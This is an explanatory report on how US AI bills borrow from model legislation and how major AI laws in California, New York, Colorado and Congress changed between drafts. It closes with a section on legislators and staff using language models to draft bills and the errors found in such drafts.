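Pham and colleagues applied their method to 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, including 240 in Congress. They selected the bills by keyword, left out budget bills, and used only the latest version of each. The keywords also matched a few unrelated measures, such as a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team on winning an agricultural contest.

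The researchers searched the bills for sentences of ten or more words from the Lawyers' Committee's Online Civil Rights Act, the draft attributed to Workday, and ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act. They counted a bill as a match if at least ten sentences from one of these texts scored 80% or more.

| Model text | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Where legislators introduced the matching bills |
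|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress 5, Illinois 2, Massachusetts 2, New York 2, Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Illinois 3, California 2, New York 1, Oklahoma 1, Rhode Island 1, Washington 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana 1, North Carolina 1, Texas 1, Utah 1 |

These 25 matches are at most 1.4% of the sample. The share is low partly because many of the bills, such as the roughly 30% that concerned task forces, had little to do with the model texts. The study's group on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems had 319 bills. If all 21 matches with the Lawyers' Committee and Workday texts were in that group, they would make up about 7% of it.

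Copying from other sources could be much more common. The count doesn't cover bills that borrowed only from another state's law, and the sample ended before ALEC adopted its Right to Compute Act.

The dates make it hard to know who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its text in December 2023, but four of the matching bills are from that year. Their sponsors might have seen an early draft, the committee might have borrowed from the bills, or both might have used an older source. Three bills from 2023 match the Workday draft, which became public only in March 2024. Pham and colleagues say they can't tell whether those bills influenced the draft or the reverse. The Utah measure that matches ALEC's text may be the 2024 act that ALEC adapted.

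Sometimes other evidence shows which text was the source. In their summary of the study, Pham and colleagues write that the Lawyers' Committee text "explicitly served as the foundation" for the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. The software showed that most of the sentences match in nearly the same order, but the model text's title on data security is missing from the bill.

The number of bills matching the Workday draft fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. According to the study, news coverage and opposition may have contributed. That is plausible, but the counts are small and the 2025 figure covers only part of the year. Sponsors could also have reworded the text, which would lower the count without reducing the draft's influence.

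### What a threshold misses

Recorded Future News had found language similar to the Workday draft in a group of bills that included Connecticut's SB 2. Pham and colleagues confirmed most of the outlet's findings and added a bill it had missed, Oklahoma's HB 3835, but SB 2 fell below their threshold.

The researchers don't explain why. Connecticut's legislators may have rewritten the borrowed provisions, and the researchers would not have seen an earlier version that was closer to the draft. The bill's length may also have mattered. The researchers reduced all 245 bills of more than 5,000 words to the passages around their keywords, keeping 23% of the text on average, so they could have lost copied sentences elsewhere in a long bill.

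Counting sentences is also a poor way to measure legal influence, because a bill that copied ten routine sentences about record-keeping would count as a match but one that copied only the Workday draft's disputed definition of a "controlling factor" would not. Searching for a particular provision and likely rewordings of it is a better way to check whether a bill adopted it.

The ten-sentence threshold is also easier to meet for the Lawyers' Committee text, which is longer than the other two and so gives a bill more sentences to match.

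### Comparing what bills require

Brown researchers have also compared AI bills by what they require, using a framework called AISLE. People scored 23 bills by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bill requires an impact assessment, according to the Center for Technological Responsibility's *Understanding AI Legislation*. To compare a bill with a model bill, the researchers divided the number of "yes" answers the two shared by the number of questions on which either had a "yes". If a bill had 20 "yes" answers and a model had 25, with 15 in common, the overlap would be 15 out of 30, or 50%.

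A provision that a legislator has completely rewritten still counts under this method if it does the same job. The researchers found that many bills were closer to one model bill than to the others. This is weak evidence of copying, though, because two people who separately wrote bills on AI discrimination would probably both require impact assessments. The center also acknowledges that its sample of bills doesn't represent all AI legislation and that it had few scorers, most of whom had a background in policy.

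AISLE also found that 83% of the bills had definitions of AI that closely resembled established ones. Much of the shared text in AI bills may therefore be standard wording that nobody is trying to hide.

Bills rarely acknowledge their sources, but state guidance on AI in schools often does, which makes copying easier to trace. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Some states had reproduced model guidance from TeachAI, a nonprofit, almost word for word, and 78% of the documents cited the group. Wisconsin's guidance describes some material as "borrowed from" Washington.

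### How common copying is in general

The largest count of copied bills covers all subjects and predates nearly all AI legislation. It comes from *You elected them to write new laws*, a two-year investigation published in 2019 by USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. The two newspapers compared known model bills with nearly a million bills introduced in Congress and all 50 states over eight years. They found at least 10,000 that legislators had copied almost entirely from model bills, and more than 2,100 of these became law.

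Copies therefore made up about 1% of all the bills. The share in the AI study was similar, but this may be a coincidence because the methods and the sets of model bills were so different. The newspapers' figure is also a minimum, since their software searched for identical text and missed bills that reworded an idea. In a separate analysis, the Center for Public Integrity found tens of thousands of bills with identical phrases, but that figure is harder to interpret because many bills share standard legal phrases.

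The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Konstantin Kashin gathered nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group to compare with state legislation from 1995 to 2013 for *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* (2015). *The Lavatories of Democracy* (Farrell, 2019) cited work by Hertel-Fernandez to dispute a reporter's claim that nobody had measured how much model text reaches bills and laws.

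The newspapers also interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew that they had sponsored model legislation, while 20 said they didn't know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, was stunned to learn that he had sponsored or cosponsored 72 copied bills, though he was the main sponsor of only one. Pennsylvania's legislators recruit cosponsors with short memos that include neither the bill's text nor its author's name.

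Official drafters copy model text too. The director of Pennsylvania's drafting office said the office frequently copies directly from model legislation, though the legislator decides whether to use the result. In Wisconsin, the Assembly speaker's office sent drafters a model bill on campus speech and asked that it be "drafted as stated".

The public now has less help in finding such bills. The Center for Public Integrity built a tool that let anyone search for a bill's text in other states, according to the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*. The center closed in 2025, and its website is now only an archive. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) suggests that AI agents could do similar searches by finding related bills in a database and calculating how similar they are.

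### Which legislators copy

*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) used a leaked internal ALEC document that listed 231 state enactments of ALEC model bills in 1995. It combined this list with a survey of state legislators from the same year to test which features of a legislature went with more enactments. The statistical model predicted about 14 enactments in a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy relative to campaigning and other work, and about two where they spent the most. Conservative legislatures also enacted more of the bills.

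Hertel-Fernandez then looked at 1,236 legislators in ten states. Just over half had sponsored at least one ALEC bill, and about 36% of non-Republicans had. Legislators with no committee leadership role relied on ALEC for a predicted 17% of their bills, compared with 7% for those with three or more such roles. Among the most conservative legislators, the figures were 35% and 10%. Committee leaders usually have more staff and expertise, which probably explains much of the difference. An Oregon representative who called ALEC "a great resource" had a staff of two part-timers.

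The enactment data cover only a single year. They also came from ALEC, which might have exaggerated its success, but this is a smaller weakness because the document was for internal use and Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all its entries to real legislation in the ten states.

Political scientists have found a similar pattern in copying between states. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) collected nearly 400 enacted bills on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014. They used cosine similarity to compare each bill with the most similar earlier law on the same policy. Because a state can copy a law only if it adopts the policy, they modeled the decision to adopt separately from the amount of copying.

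Less professional legislatures, meaning those with shorter sessions, smaller staffs and lower pay, copied more. In the main estimate, a New Hampshire law was about 21 points more similar to its closest earlier law than a California law was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Low spending on staff seemed to be the main reason, but that result did not hold up in a second statistical model. Laws were also about nine points more similar when an interest group had written a model bill on the policy.

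A law can score high for similarity to an earlier law and still differ from it in an important way. Oklahoma's 2011 "stand your ground" law scored 88 when compared with Florida's 2005 law, but it extended legal protection to people who use deadly force at work.

These findings fit some AI cases. New Hampshire, which had the least professional legislature in the study, came close to passing a near-copy of ALEC's Right to Compute Act. But in the ACLU and Brown study, 12 of the 20 state bills that matched a model came from California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York, which have some of the country's most professional legislatures. New York, Massachusetts and California also introduced the most AI bills, so they had more chances to match. Twenty bills are too few to show whether AI is an exception.

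Copying can also spread errors. According to Hansen and colleagues, Missouri's governor once vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake legislators had copied from an ALEC model. Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) reported that in later research by Jansa on organ donation, more copying was associated with about 12% less success in registering donors. States that copy more may also have less money to carry out a program, which could explain part of the difference.

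### Whether the copying made a difference

There is good evidence that some AI bills contain model text, but it is harder to know whether their sponsors would have introduced something similar anyway. Senator Markey had sponsored bills against algorithmic discrimination before the Lawyers' Committee published its model, so the model probably influenced the content of the AI Civil Rights Act more than his decision to introduce it.

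Interviews can help show why a legislator introduced a bill. Joe Haveman, a Michigan legislator interviewed for the 2019 investigation, described sponsoring a bill to protect a packaging company from asbestos lawsuits after a lobbyist brought him a draft. "Somebody targeted me, and I had to do it," Haveman said. An account like this is much stronger evidence of a bill existing because of an outside group than a similarity score is. Nobody seems to have systematically interviewed the sponsors of AI bills about where their text came from.

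It is even harder to establish whether model text helps a bill pass. About 21% of the copied bills in the 2019 investigation became law. Democracy Forward (2025), an advocacy group that opposes ALEC, cites nearly the same rate for bills based on ALEC's models (more than 600 of 2,900). ALEC's own figures for 2009 give a rate of 14% (115 of 826). These rates don't show that copying helped, because advocacy groups look for sympathetic legislatures and supply witnesses and lobbying. Hansen and colleagues found that states were more likely to adopt a policy when a model bill existed, but groups may write model bills for policies that are already gaining support.

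There appears to be no evidence on whether model text helps AI bills pass. The ACLU and Brown study counted introduced bills and did not test whether matching ones passed more often. A fair test would compare AI bills that use model text with AI bills that don't, where both have similar aims, similarly powerful sponsors, and the same legislature and year. With only 25 matches across 11 states and Congress, there would be hardly any pairs to compare.

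## How four AI proposals changed on the way to statutory text

Too few AI bills match a model text for statistics to explain why a particular law reads as it does. Comparing successive versions of the same proposal, which legislatures publish and date, is more useful. For the best-known AI proposals in California, New York, Colorado and Congress, these versions often show whose words a bill contains and what its sponsors gave up, though they are less helpful in explaining why the sponsors gave it up.

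### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024 would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophes. A California State Senate press release names the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action among its co-sponsors. An early version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certifications and charge fees. Before passing the bill, legislators replaced the division with a Board of Frontier Models, which would have helped issue guidance, set auditing standards and update the law's scope by regulation.

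Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. It would then have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have had to hire independent auditors. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model.

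Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The bill's requirements also applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading.

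Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test that excused smaller companies from most duties, although following the veto message would have meant dropping the size tests and concentrating on risky uses. The bill still made no distinction between a model that writes poems and one that helps run a power station. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The stated reasons for the veto therefore explain little about the text that followed. The bigger change was in what the law required companies to do.

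### What SB 53 took from the expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on June 17. The report took no position on any bill. SB 53 existed by then, but it dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the duties on transparency and incident reports in July.

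Several of the act's findings repeat the report's key principles almost word for word, judging by AGORA's copy of the act. One principle names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The act repeats this sentence but omits third-party evaluations.

Part of an operative provision also seems to come from the report. The Department of Technology's criteria for recommending new definitions closely follow three criteria the report suggested for choosing a threshold, such as whether outsiders can verify the threshold.

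These are the report's main recommendations that have a section in the act. The 22757 numbers refer to California's Business and Professions Code.

- Disclosure of safety and security practices: section 22757.12(a), under which large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers, among other things, how they protect model weights.
- Disclosure of testing before release: section 22757.12(c), which requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
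- Incident reports: section 22757.13, which requires reports from developers and also accepts them from the public, as the report recommended.
- Whistleblower protection: sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code.
- A way to update thresholds: section 22757.14, though the department can only make recommendations.

SB 53 omits other recommendations, including a legal safe harbor for independent researchers who test models. Bommasani and colleagues wanted one because companies' terms of service often forbid such research, and researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for the same protection in an open letter. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to let outsiders assess a model. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, but a developer might satisfy that requirement by writing that it rarely uses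 them.

The act also doesn't require developers to disclose a model's downstream impact, such as how many people use it and for what. Developers were least open about this subject, scoring 15% on average in the transparency index that the report cites. The report also recommended more openness about how developers acquire training data. SB 53 doesn't require that either, although a separate 2024 law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

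The act went against the report's advice on one point. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against using customary measures of a company's size to decide whom to regulate, since a small developer can build an influential and risky model. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. SB 53 uses one such measure, annual revenue. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted the report's warning in a letter asking for amendments. The bill's supporters could quote the report in favor of nearly all the bill's other provisions.

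### What the September amendments removed

The working group can't explain the final text on its own, because legislators narrowed the bill again in September 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they did so to address opponents' concerns. The changes included:

- dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million
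- cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections
- letting developers send summaries of risk assessments for internal models to the state confidentially instead of publishing them

The change for contractors matters because developers often hire outsiders to attack their models and look for dangerous behavior. If one of them reported that a model could help build a biological weapon and then lost the contract, the act's whistleblower protections would not apply. The report had identified coverage of contractors as a central question, noting that broader coverage could improve accountability but would cost companies more.

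Wiener didn't obviously need these changes to win votes. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0, and the Assembly committee had approved the bill 10–0. The sponsors may have been trying to secure the governor's signature or reduce industry opposition, but the committee's analysis doesn't record who asked for which change. The amendments were printed within a week of the September 11 hearing, and the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

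Companies also influenced the text less visibly. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told the committee that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed, such as publishing a policy on how they test for severe risks. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish such a policy and comply with it, so the more a developer promises, the more it is legally required to do. Anthropic preferred this approach to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

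### New York's two RAISE Acts

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still changing. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, pointed out that parts of the RAISE Act mirrored SB 1047. In particular, the act would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025).

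The bill also required a developer's safety protocol to describe its tests in detail, including whether they considered that someone might modify the model or that the model might evade control. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, developers had to keep test records for as long as the model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests.

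The RAISE Act's penalties also resemble those in SB 1047, which would have fined a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The RAISE Act, which applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, set the same amounts as fixed maximums. This may be a coincidence, but if New York's drafters did convert the percentages, they made the fines easier to calculate and much lower for the largest models. For a first offense involving a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum would have been $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $10 million under the RAISE Act.

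Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that legislators pass agreed "chapter amendments" in the next session. Legislators introduced these on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed them on March 27.

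For 14 weeks, the official text was one that its supporters had promised to replace. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warned readers that it described the agreed law rather than the one "literally enacted".

The word "amendments" is also misleading, because the 2026 bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one. Much of the new text came from California. Both states' acts use the same compute and revenue tests, and both require a published framework, reports of critical safety incidents and an explanation of how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. Both also provide that a loss in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

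One of New York's findings differs from California's by only one word and a capital letter. California's legislature wrote that it wanted more transparency, "but" that collective safety would also depend on developers taking due care. New York's version replaces "but" with "and", which slightly weakens the sentence because "but" signals that transparency isn't enough. The two sentences are more than 98% similar by the character-based measure that the ACLU and Brown University researchers used to find copied bills.

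New York's legislators adopted California's duties but kept their own shorter deadline for incident reports. They also created an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee compliance, with broad power to write rules. California's legislators had considered a new regulator in 2024 but dropped the idea. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the New York office and pay assessments to cover its costs, according to BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service. A developer that doesn't file can owe $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

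The drafters removed the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If vagueness had been the only problem, they could have defined "unreasonable risk" or listed the tests a model had to pass.

A smaller change does look like a clarification. If someone unconnected with the developer has modified a model, the agreement quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lets the developer explain the limits of what it knows in its incident report. In California, business groups had asked for a broader rule freeing the original developer of its obligations for substantially modified models. New York's wording gives developers part of that but still requires incidents to be reported.

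### Colorado's act and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 AI Act grew instead out of a multistate group of legislators. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, began organizing the group in 2023 to learn about AI and develop compatible bills, with the Future of Privacy Forum as convener. Maroney's own bill, SB 2, passed Connecticut's Senate in 2024 but failed in the House. Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado senator in the same group, sponsored a similar bill, which became law that May.

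The group gave legislators a shared text without an outside organization's model bill, although outsiders probably influenced the text. SB 2, for example, had language similar to the draft attributed to Workday. Colorado's act differed from that draft on the most disputed point by covering AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, even if it was not the "controlling factor".

Most of the act depended on the definitions of two terms. A "high-risk" system was one that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. The label depended on use, so a simple program that scored job applicants was high-risk, while a frontier model that wrote poems was not. "Algorithmic discrimination" meant unlawful differential treatment or impact caused by the use of an AI system. Developers and deployers (the businesses that use the systems)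 had to take reasonable care to protect people from it, and most deployers had to carry out impact assessments.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They spent two years and three legislative sessions trying, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). When they couldn't agree on new wording in 2025, they postponed the act's start date from February to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in federal court, and the state's attorney general promised not to enforce it while new legislation was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

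Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. Rodriguez was again a sponsor, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the text as the result of several years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and people worried about costs to business.

The new act drops both central terms. It regulates "automated decision-making technology", a term already used in California's privacy regulations, instead of "high-risk" systems. To be covered, the technology must process personal data and "materially influence" a consequential decision. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is gone. Businesses must instead give notices, explain adverse decisions, let people correct their data and offer human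 review.

The old act required employers to look for discrimination before anyone complained, but gave rejected job applicants fewer details to act on. The new act gives them an explanation and a chance to object. But each applicant sees only their own result, so none may notice if the software rejects older people slightly too often, a pattern that an impact assessment was meant to find.

Discrimination remains illegal under other laws. According to Holland & Knight (2026), SB 26-189 voids contract clauses that would make someone else cover a party's liability for its own discriminatory use of the technology. A software vendor therefore can't use its standard contract to make an employer pay for the vendor's own discrimination. The firm also lists new accommodations for health care providers, insurers, lenders, schools and makers of medical devices.

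Small businesses did lose an exemption in the bargain. The 2024 act exempted small deployers from some duties, and Alston & Bird notes that the replacement does not. Small businesses may have had less reason to fight for the exemption because the remaining duties are lighter.

The text still isn't quite settled. The attorney general must write rules by January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect, according to Particle News' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay that date.

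### Federal preemption

While the states revised their laws, supporters of federal preemption were trying to write a clause that would override some of those laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump then stated the aim in an executive order on December 11, 2025, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", as Davis Wright Tremaine quoted it. The White House's March 2026 framework was a little closer to drafting instructions. The White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but to let them keep their general laws that protect children. A drafter would still have had to decide what counts as development.

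Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on using or deploying one.

The line between regulating development and regulating deployment is hard to apply. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but the report mostly describes what the developer did beforehand, such as assessing catastrophic risk. California could argue that the duty concerns deployment, and a developer could argue that it concerns development. A state law barring chatbots from encouraging self-harm would raise a similar question if a developer could comply only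 by training the model differently.

Trahan's office released a document that was clearer than the draft. It said the bill would preempt California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks that identify AI-generated content. It also said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. But the draft doesn't distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it, and a court would apply the statute rather than the document.

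Part of the federal draft closely resembles the California law it would displace. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, requires them to publish frameworks, and defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds of 50 people harmed and $1 billion in damage. Its penalty could be much heavier because its $1 million maximum applies per day, while California's applies per violation.

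Safety groups still objected. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law. He said state laws already did far more for child safety and consumers.

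The exception for use and deployment partly answers Steinhauser's objection, because many of those laws would survive, but it doesn't address Carson's point about speed. AI can change a lot in three years, and a state that discovered a new danger in how companies train models would have to wait for Congress. The draft's supporters can reply that developers need one set of rules and that the bar is temporary. The strength of that reply depends on whether Congress would keep the federal rules up to date, and its record on AI so far is not encouraging.

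In July Obernolte put a narrower set of frontier duties into the FRONTIER Act. Neither that bill nor the broader draft appears to have become law by early December 2026. California's act was therefore still in force, and New York's was due to take effect in January.

### What changed, and why

| Text | Who is covered | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Details left to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
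| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training cost | Prevent critical harm and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Attorney General | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Scope and audit standards, to state officials |
| SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Content of frameworks, to companies |
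| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Follow a safety protocol and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Attorney General | $10 million, then $30 million | Content of protocols, to companies |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Financial services office and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | Rules, to the new office |
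| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Attorney General | $20,000 per violation | Optional rules, to the Attorney General |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Developers and deployers of technology that materially influences consequential decisions | Give notices, explanations, corrections and human review | Attorney General | State consumer protection penalties | Rules, to the Attorney General |
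| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework | State attorneys general, among others | $1 million per day | Risk thresholds, to companies |

In all three states, legislators first passed a duty to prevent harm and ended up with a law that mostly requires disclosure. Companies strongly preferred disclosure, and governors were reluctant to sign anything stronger. Drafting problems alone can't explain the change. An unreasonable risk of an unprecedented catastrophe is hard to define, and Hochul had a fair point about specificity. But courts have applied standards of reasonable care for generations, and a drafter could have made these standards more precise with examples, safe harbors or required tests.

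A rough way to tell whether a change came from drafting or bargaining is to check whether the old wording was unclear. "$10 million" is as clear as "$1 million", so the lower penalty in SB 53 must have been a political choice, as were the higher revenue test and the removal of audits. The Assembly committee's statement about opponents' concerns is direct evidence that these changes were political.

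The clause excluding falls in share prices from property damage is a drafting improvement. SB 53 treats more than $1 billion in property damage as catastrophic, so without the clause someone could have argued that an incident was catastrophic because it cut the value of a $100 billion company by 2%. Closing this gap benefited developers, but a careful drafter would have wanted to close it anyway. Legislators also folded the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", which left readers with one fewer term to learn.

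Colorado's change from "substantial factor" to "materially influence" is harder to classify. Neither phrase specifies how much weight a manager can give a software score before the law applies. The drafters may have changed the wording as a compromise over how many businesses to cover, or to distance the new law from an act that had become unpopular.

New York's legislators took most of their duties for developers from California but disagreed about regulators, giving an agency the power to write rules. California had moved in the opposite direction, from a proposed division to a board and then to annual recommendations. Both choices were probably political, since either arrangement is easy to draft.

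The public versions don't show why SB 53 has no safe harbor for researchers. Opponents may have resisted one, or the drafters may have worried that a state can't protect researchers from federal hacking law. The versions also don't show who deleted "third-party evaluations" from the borrowed finding. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order against inconsistent state laws. Matching California's text was an obvious way to reduce the inconsistency, but the timing doesn't prove that the order influenced the agreement. The governor and legislative leaders had settled the main changes before the public saw the amending bill.

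## Drafting bills with language models

A legislator can now get a first draft of a bill without relying on an outside group or copying another state's law. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can turn a one-line idea into pages of numbered sections within minutes. It is harder to tell whether the text would work as law, and much of the evidence comes from people who have to fix these drafts.

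### What legislators and staff use the models for

In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution supporting Congress's attention to AI, using text that ChatGPT generated. According to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, Lieu called it the first federal legislation written by AI. A resolution like that creates no duties, so a mistake in it would do little harm. Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona representative, took a bigger risk in 2024 by using ChatGPT to help draft part of a bill regulating political deepfakes, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026).

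Everyday use seems to involve more research than drafting. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative with no office or paid staff, told McQue that she had used language models to look at how other states protect the data they hold. This led her to a California law. She asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had worked on such laws, and then introduced a bill based on California's. Priestley also uploads draft provisions and asks for revisions, and she uses models to shorten long bills to a few sentences for colleagues whose support she wants. Another person checks the results.

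Some tools check text against procedural rules. The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, built a "Byrd Bot" for budget bills that can pass the Senate by a simple majority, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, every provision in such a bill must affect the budget. The bot is meant to identify provisions that opponents could challenge and to generate text that complies. Supporters of preempting state AI laws might find it useful, since they tried in 2025 to pass a moratorium on those laws in a budget bill.

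Companies sell drafting tools too. FiscalNote's PolicyNote tracks legislation, helps draft it and predicts whether bills will pass. Vulcan Technologies offers a system that generates proposed statutes and regulations with supporting citations. Virginia's governor ordered state agencies to use Vulcan's technology to find regulations they could cut. McQue also listed the US Department of Education as a user, but Vulcan's chief executive denied this in a comment on the article.

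Nobody knows how many bills contain AI-written text, because legislators rarely have to disclose it. In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee with a summary that included the words "Claude responded", according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Luna said AI had not written the amendment itself and that most staff use AI.

### What goes wrong in the drafts

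In August 2026 Politico reported that AI-written drafts were straining the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. It interviewed eight current or former officials who had experience with the office. One person who had advised the office on AI said its attorneys spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than writing the text from scratch would take, according to The Next Web. Some of these drafts come from outside Congress. A source told Politico that outside organizations were asking Claude or ChatGPT to write the legislative language itself, according to Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying*.

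Wade Ballou, who used to head the office, said AI struggles to tell whether a bill should provide a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Suppose a sponsor wants to help small AI developers pay for safety audits that cost $100,000 each. A deduction would lower a profitable company's taxable income by $100,000, saving it $21,000 at the 21% federal corporate rate. A full tax credit could save it $100,000. A startup with no profits owes no income tax, so it would get nothing that year from a deduction or an ordinary credit, but it could use a grant. If the sponsor asks only for "financial support for audits", a good drafter will ask which of these the sponsor wants, but a model may pick one without mentioning the others.

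Definitions can cause similar trouble. If a bill to fund state AI offices defined "state" as the 50 states, it would leave out Washington, DC, and tribal nations. The omission might be deliberate, but a sponsor who hadn't considered it would probably not notice.

Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists incorrect citations and wrong terms among the mistakes in these bills. A wrong section number is especially serious in a bill that amends existing law. For example, a bill to shorten California's deadline for AI incident reports has to amend section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code. If the draft cited 22757.12, it would amend the section on safety frameworks instead.

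These accounts are credible, but nobody has published a comparison of the hours that attorneys spend on AI-written drafts and on other requests. The claim that fixing a draft takes longer than writing one came from one unnamed person. Staff also told Politico that people tend not to mention using AI, so attorneys are most likely to recognize an AI-written draft when it is bad, and they may have handled many competent ones without knowing it.

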